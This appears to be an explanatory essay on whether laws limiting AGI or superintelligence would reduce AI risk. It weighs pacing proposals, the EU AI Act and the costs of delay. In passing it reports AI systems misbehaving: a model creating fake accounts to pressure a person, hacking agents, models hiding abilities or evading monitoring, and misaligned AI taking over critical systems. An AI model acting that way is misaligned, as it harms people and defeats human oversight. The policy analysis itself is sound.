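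People's reactions could also do harm. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it. The conflict could begin before AGI exists, if enough people expect it, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. A government might respond by slowing the use of AI and supporting those who lost out, which would help repair the damage. It might also respond with force, and the fighting would do more.

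## Whether stopping short of AGI would remove the risks

Governments could also forbid the most capable AI and leave the rest alone. If it worked, a ban would remove the risks that only AGI or superintelligence can create. It would do nothing about police facial recognition, the hacking agents of autumn 2026 or chatbots that outargue champion debaters, because these already exist. The ban's effect would depend on where it set the limit and whether anyone could tell when a system had exceeded it.

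### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers would keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

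The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Taken literally, this definition would allow AGI that only equalled the best people. But several of the institute's stated concerns, such as job losses and the erosion of civil liberties, do not depend on superintelligence. Wages could collapse once machines matched people at every task, and narrow AI already helps governments suppress protest.

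A ban on superintelligence would help most against dangers that come from AI surpassing people, such as methods of attack that nobody has thought of. But it might have to take effect well before superintelligence exists. If AGI could do AI research, a company might go from a legal system to an illegal one within months, so a regulator would have to restrict the research as well as the final product.

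### Tools but not AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, proposes an earlier limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants AI tools to be built that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject and then waits for the next one is general and capable, but has little autonomy.

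To enforce this, Aguirre would have governments track large stocks of AI chips and cap the computation any one system can use at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence. The cap on running a system would still allow the computing power of 100 to 10,000 human brains, by the estimates Restrepo cites.

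Keeping autonomy low would reduce the danger of AI pursuing an unintended goal for months. It would also keep people in many jobs, since someone would have to direct the tools. But a tool with little autonomy could still advise a terrorist, and a narrow tool could still identify protesters.

The proposal's main weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. Anyone with an open-weight model can write software that turns it into an agent. People could also connect many legal tools into a network that does what no single tool is allowed to do, as in Drexler's services or patchwork AGI. The cap on computing power would make this harder, but only if governments counted all the machines in the network as one system.

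Aguirre's proposal would also require more of companies now than it would have in early 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had all three properties to some degree, so companies would now have to restrict existing products as well as give up future ones.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law banning superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

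The definition seems to have changed by the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability, with no mention of matching it. An AGI that equalled the best people at everything would be illegal under the first wording but perhaps legal under the second, unless it could also disempower humanity. Today's language models match most people at a broad range of written tasks, so the first wording might have covered them too.

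The bill would also restrict AI well below superintelligence. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

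Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these characteristics. In the incidents of July 2026, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real person, which makes the objection hard to dismiss. A regulator could avoid banning every chatbot by banning only systems that do these things well or often, but it would then need a threshold for each one.

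The precursor rules could also do more good than the ban, because a system that helps people design a biological weapon is dangerous even if it never leads to superintelligence. The bill would still leave narrow surveillance software and social media feeds largely alone, and it could not recall open-weight models already downloaded.

The bill would also bind only the United States at first, though it tells the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause without such an agreement. A US ban might delay superintelligence only for as long as other countries took to catch up, if they kept working towards it. Cappelletti thinks the bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

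### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's objection

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested a more flexible limit on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

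Altman and Brockman's proposal is mainly a way to keep AI from getting so far ahead of people that they can't monitor it. It would not prevent AGI, or even some degree of superintelligence, and it would not address harm from less capable systems. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not.

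They suggest measuring progress with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives the correct next words in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain figure. Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it also reflects better training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it for this reason.

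In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in response and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it omits reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan compared four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

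Kaplan also objects that companies could react by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model weaker. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Members of the AI Futures Project share some of these worries. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in a test text, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but might miss subtler ones.

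Larsen and colleagues also think that reinforcement learning and other later training could plausibly turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would slow progress somewhat, and companies could improve a common standard once they had one. The objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using it alongside other measurements.

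### Why the line is hard to locate

A law can set a limit on what AI can do, on what goes into building it or on how people use it.

Limits on what a model can do address people's fears most directly, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and by then a company may already have built a superintelligence. The model might also hide some abilities, or gain new ones when somebody gives it better tools. And AI abilities are so uneven that a model might be superhuman at hacking and mathematics but fail to plan a course of lectures.

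Limits on inputs can apply before training starts, but they become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling at the rate Davidson and colleagues cite, and a model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, training a model with the same ability in three years would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵, well below Aguirre's cap. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but it would affect more and more companies and universities.

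Loss falls between the two. It measures something the model can do, but a company can track it during pretraining and stop at the limit. But Kaplan's comparison shows that stopping there does not determine how capable the finished system will be.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, focuses on how people use AI. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for others, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules apply to simple systems too, so a crude program that unfairly rejects applicants could break EU law even though a ban on superintelligence would allow it.

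The Act also regulates general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Because crossing the threshold leads to these extra duties, an error in setting it does less damage than if it led to a ban. For example, if the threshold is too low, developers must run unnecessary tests on some harmless models.

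The European Commission can change the threshold or apply the rules to a model below it. The Act counts computation from all stages of training, including reinforcement learning, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments' rules assumed more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining, just as companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning.

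The Act does more than the bans to address present harms, but less to address the most extreme ones. It would let a company develop superintelligence if the company met the Act's obligations. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little protection against a coup by robot soldiers or a state that uses AI to dominate others.

### The cost of waiting

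A ban on superintelligence would also postpone its benefits. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases, detect engineered viruses early and help prevent nuclear war. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it could reduce many of the other dangers humanity faces, so a delay would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer.

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. The longer humanity goes without a defence against asteroids, for example, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk comes from making a transition, and ends once the transition is complete. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast does not halve the danger.

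On this view, the arrival of superintelligence is a step, while living with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases is a state. Suppose that each year without superintelligence carries a risk *h* of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and that building it carries a one-time risk *p*. Suppose also that, if the step succeeds, superintelligence removes the other risks. The chance of catastrophe after waiting *t* years is then

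1 − (1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *p*)

In an invented example, *h* is 0.5% a year and taking the step today carries a 10% risk. If people waited ten years and the step was still just as dangerous, the total risk would rise to 14.4%. If the delay cut the step's risk to 2%, the total would fall to 6.8%. The ten-year delay lowers the total risk only if it cuts the step's risk to below about 5.4%, which is nearly half.

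In this example, waiting also stops being worthwhile after about 21 years. By then, the accumulated state risk alone exceeds 10%, so even a perfectly safe step would not make up for the wait.

The result is very sensitive to the yearly risk:

| Other risk per year | Step risk after ten years must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

This matters for a ban that stops at AGI, because people would still be living with less capable AI while they waited. If open-weight models made biological attacks easier every year, *h* would rise and waiting would become more dangerous. If better defences lowered *h* to 0.1%, even a slightly safer step would justify a ten-year delay.

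The effect of delay on the step risk is the hardest part to estimate. Researchers could use the time to find out why models break limits they can state and develop better tests. But companies might keep finding better training methods without using them in their largest models. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. If a limit then ended suddenly, or a company broke it, years of improvements could take effect within months. A less careful developer might also catch up during the delay and take the step first. If these effects raised the step risk from 10% to 12%, the total risk after ten years would be 16.3%.

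The October 2025 statement and OpenAI's proposal both partly address this by tying the end of a limit to evidence of safety instead of a date. Under either one, the state risk could still become large before the evidence comes.

Bostrom returned to timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers the interests of people alive now. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 60 million people die each year and everyone now living will eventually die without far better medicine. Bostrom finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting for people alive now, although a short pause just before full deployment would often be best.

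That conclusion depends heavily on whose lives are counted. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so people who give those generations much weight would accept a longer delay for a small gain in safety. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since most people, unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, would have no say in a company's decision to build superintelligence. And if AI tools could provide many of the medical benefits, as Aguirre hopes, fewer people would die because of a delay.

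The example also assumes that a successful step ends the danger. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly might prevent pandemics but also keep a dictator in power for centuries.

### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

Many critics think talk of superintelligence already does harm, whatever happens to the technology. When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that year that imagined catastrophes draw attention away from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. A *Nature* editorial that June was headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

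Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about various dangers.

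Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones. The researchers used a large sample and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

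The result is good evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one danger must worry less about another. But legislators' time is harder to divide between issues than worry is, and the experiments did not test whether superintelligence takes up legislators' time, news coverage or research funding that would otherwise go to present harms. They also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage.

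The EU AI Act shows that one law can address both biased hiring software and the risks of the most capable models. However, negotiators spent much of late 2023 arguing about general-purpose models, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time. To test whether interest in superintelligence draws resources away from other AI risks, researchers could compare how funders and parliaments divided their money and time before and after that interest rose. Many other things changed in the same years, so its effect would be hard to isolate.

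### Measures that help in either case

Some policies would be worthwhile whether or not AGI arrives soon. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make very different forecasts, but writers from both sides agreed on several such policies in a joint essay in Asterisk. They think AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems at present, because nobody has solved alignment. They support transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and want governments to develop the expertise to follow what the industry is doing. They also agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI self-improvement that a company hides from the public.

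Keeping AI away from the controls of a power grid reduces the damage from ordinary software errors and makes a takeover by a misaligned AGI harder. Incident reports can help hospitals avoid faulty products now and later help governments learn about deceptive agents. Such measures can lower both kinds of risk that Bostrom distinguishes, the risk that accumulates each year and the one-time risk of the transition to AGI.

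They also require much less agreement about definitions. An inspector can check whether an AI has permission to open a dam's gates without deciding whether the AI is AGI. Screening orders for dangerous genetic material and installing security updates faster help against attackers with any kind of AI, or none.

Better measurements would help too. Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan wants companies to track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI carries out, how well people oversee their AI agents and how they divide up their computing power. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. It would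 be evidence for slow change if AI's share of the work stopped growing, but if that share approached 100% while oversight got worse, governments would have a reason to act even without agreement on whether AGI had arrived.

Outsiders need to be able to check such figures, especially when a company's own models produce some of them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. METR could not publish much of its evidence, and Anthropic's plan would help with that problem only if the evaluators could report what they found. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, so governments may have to require such access by law.
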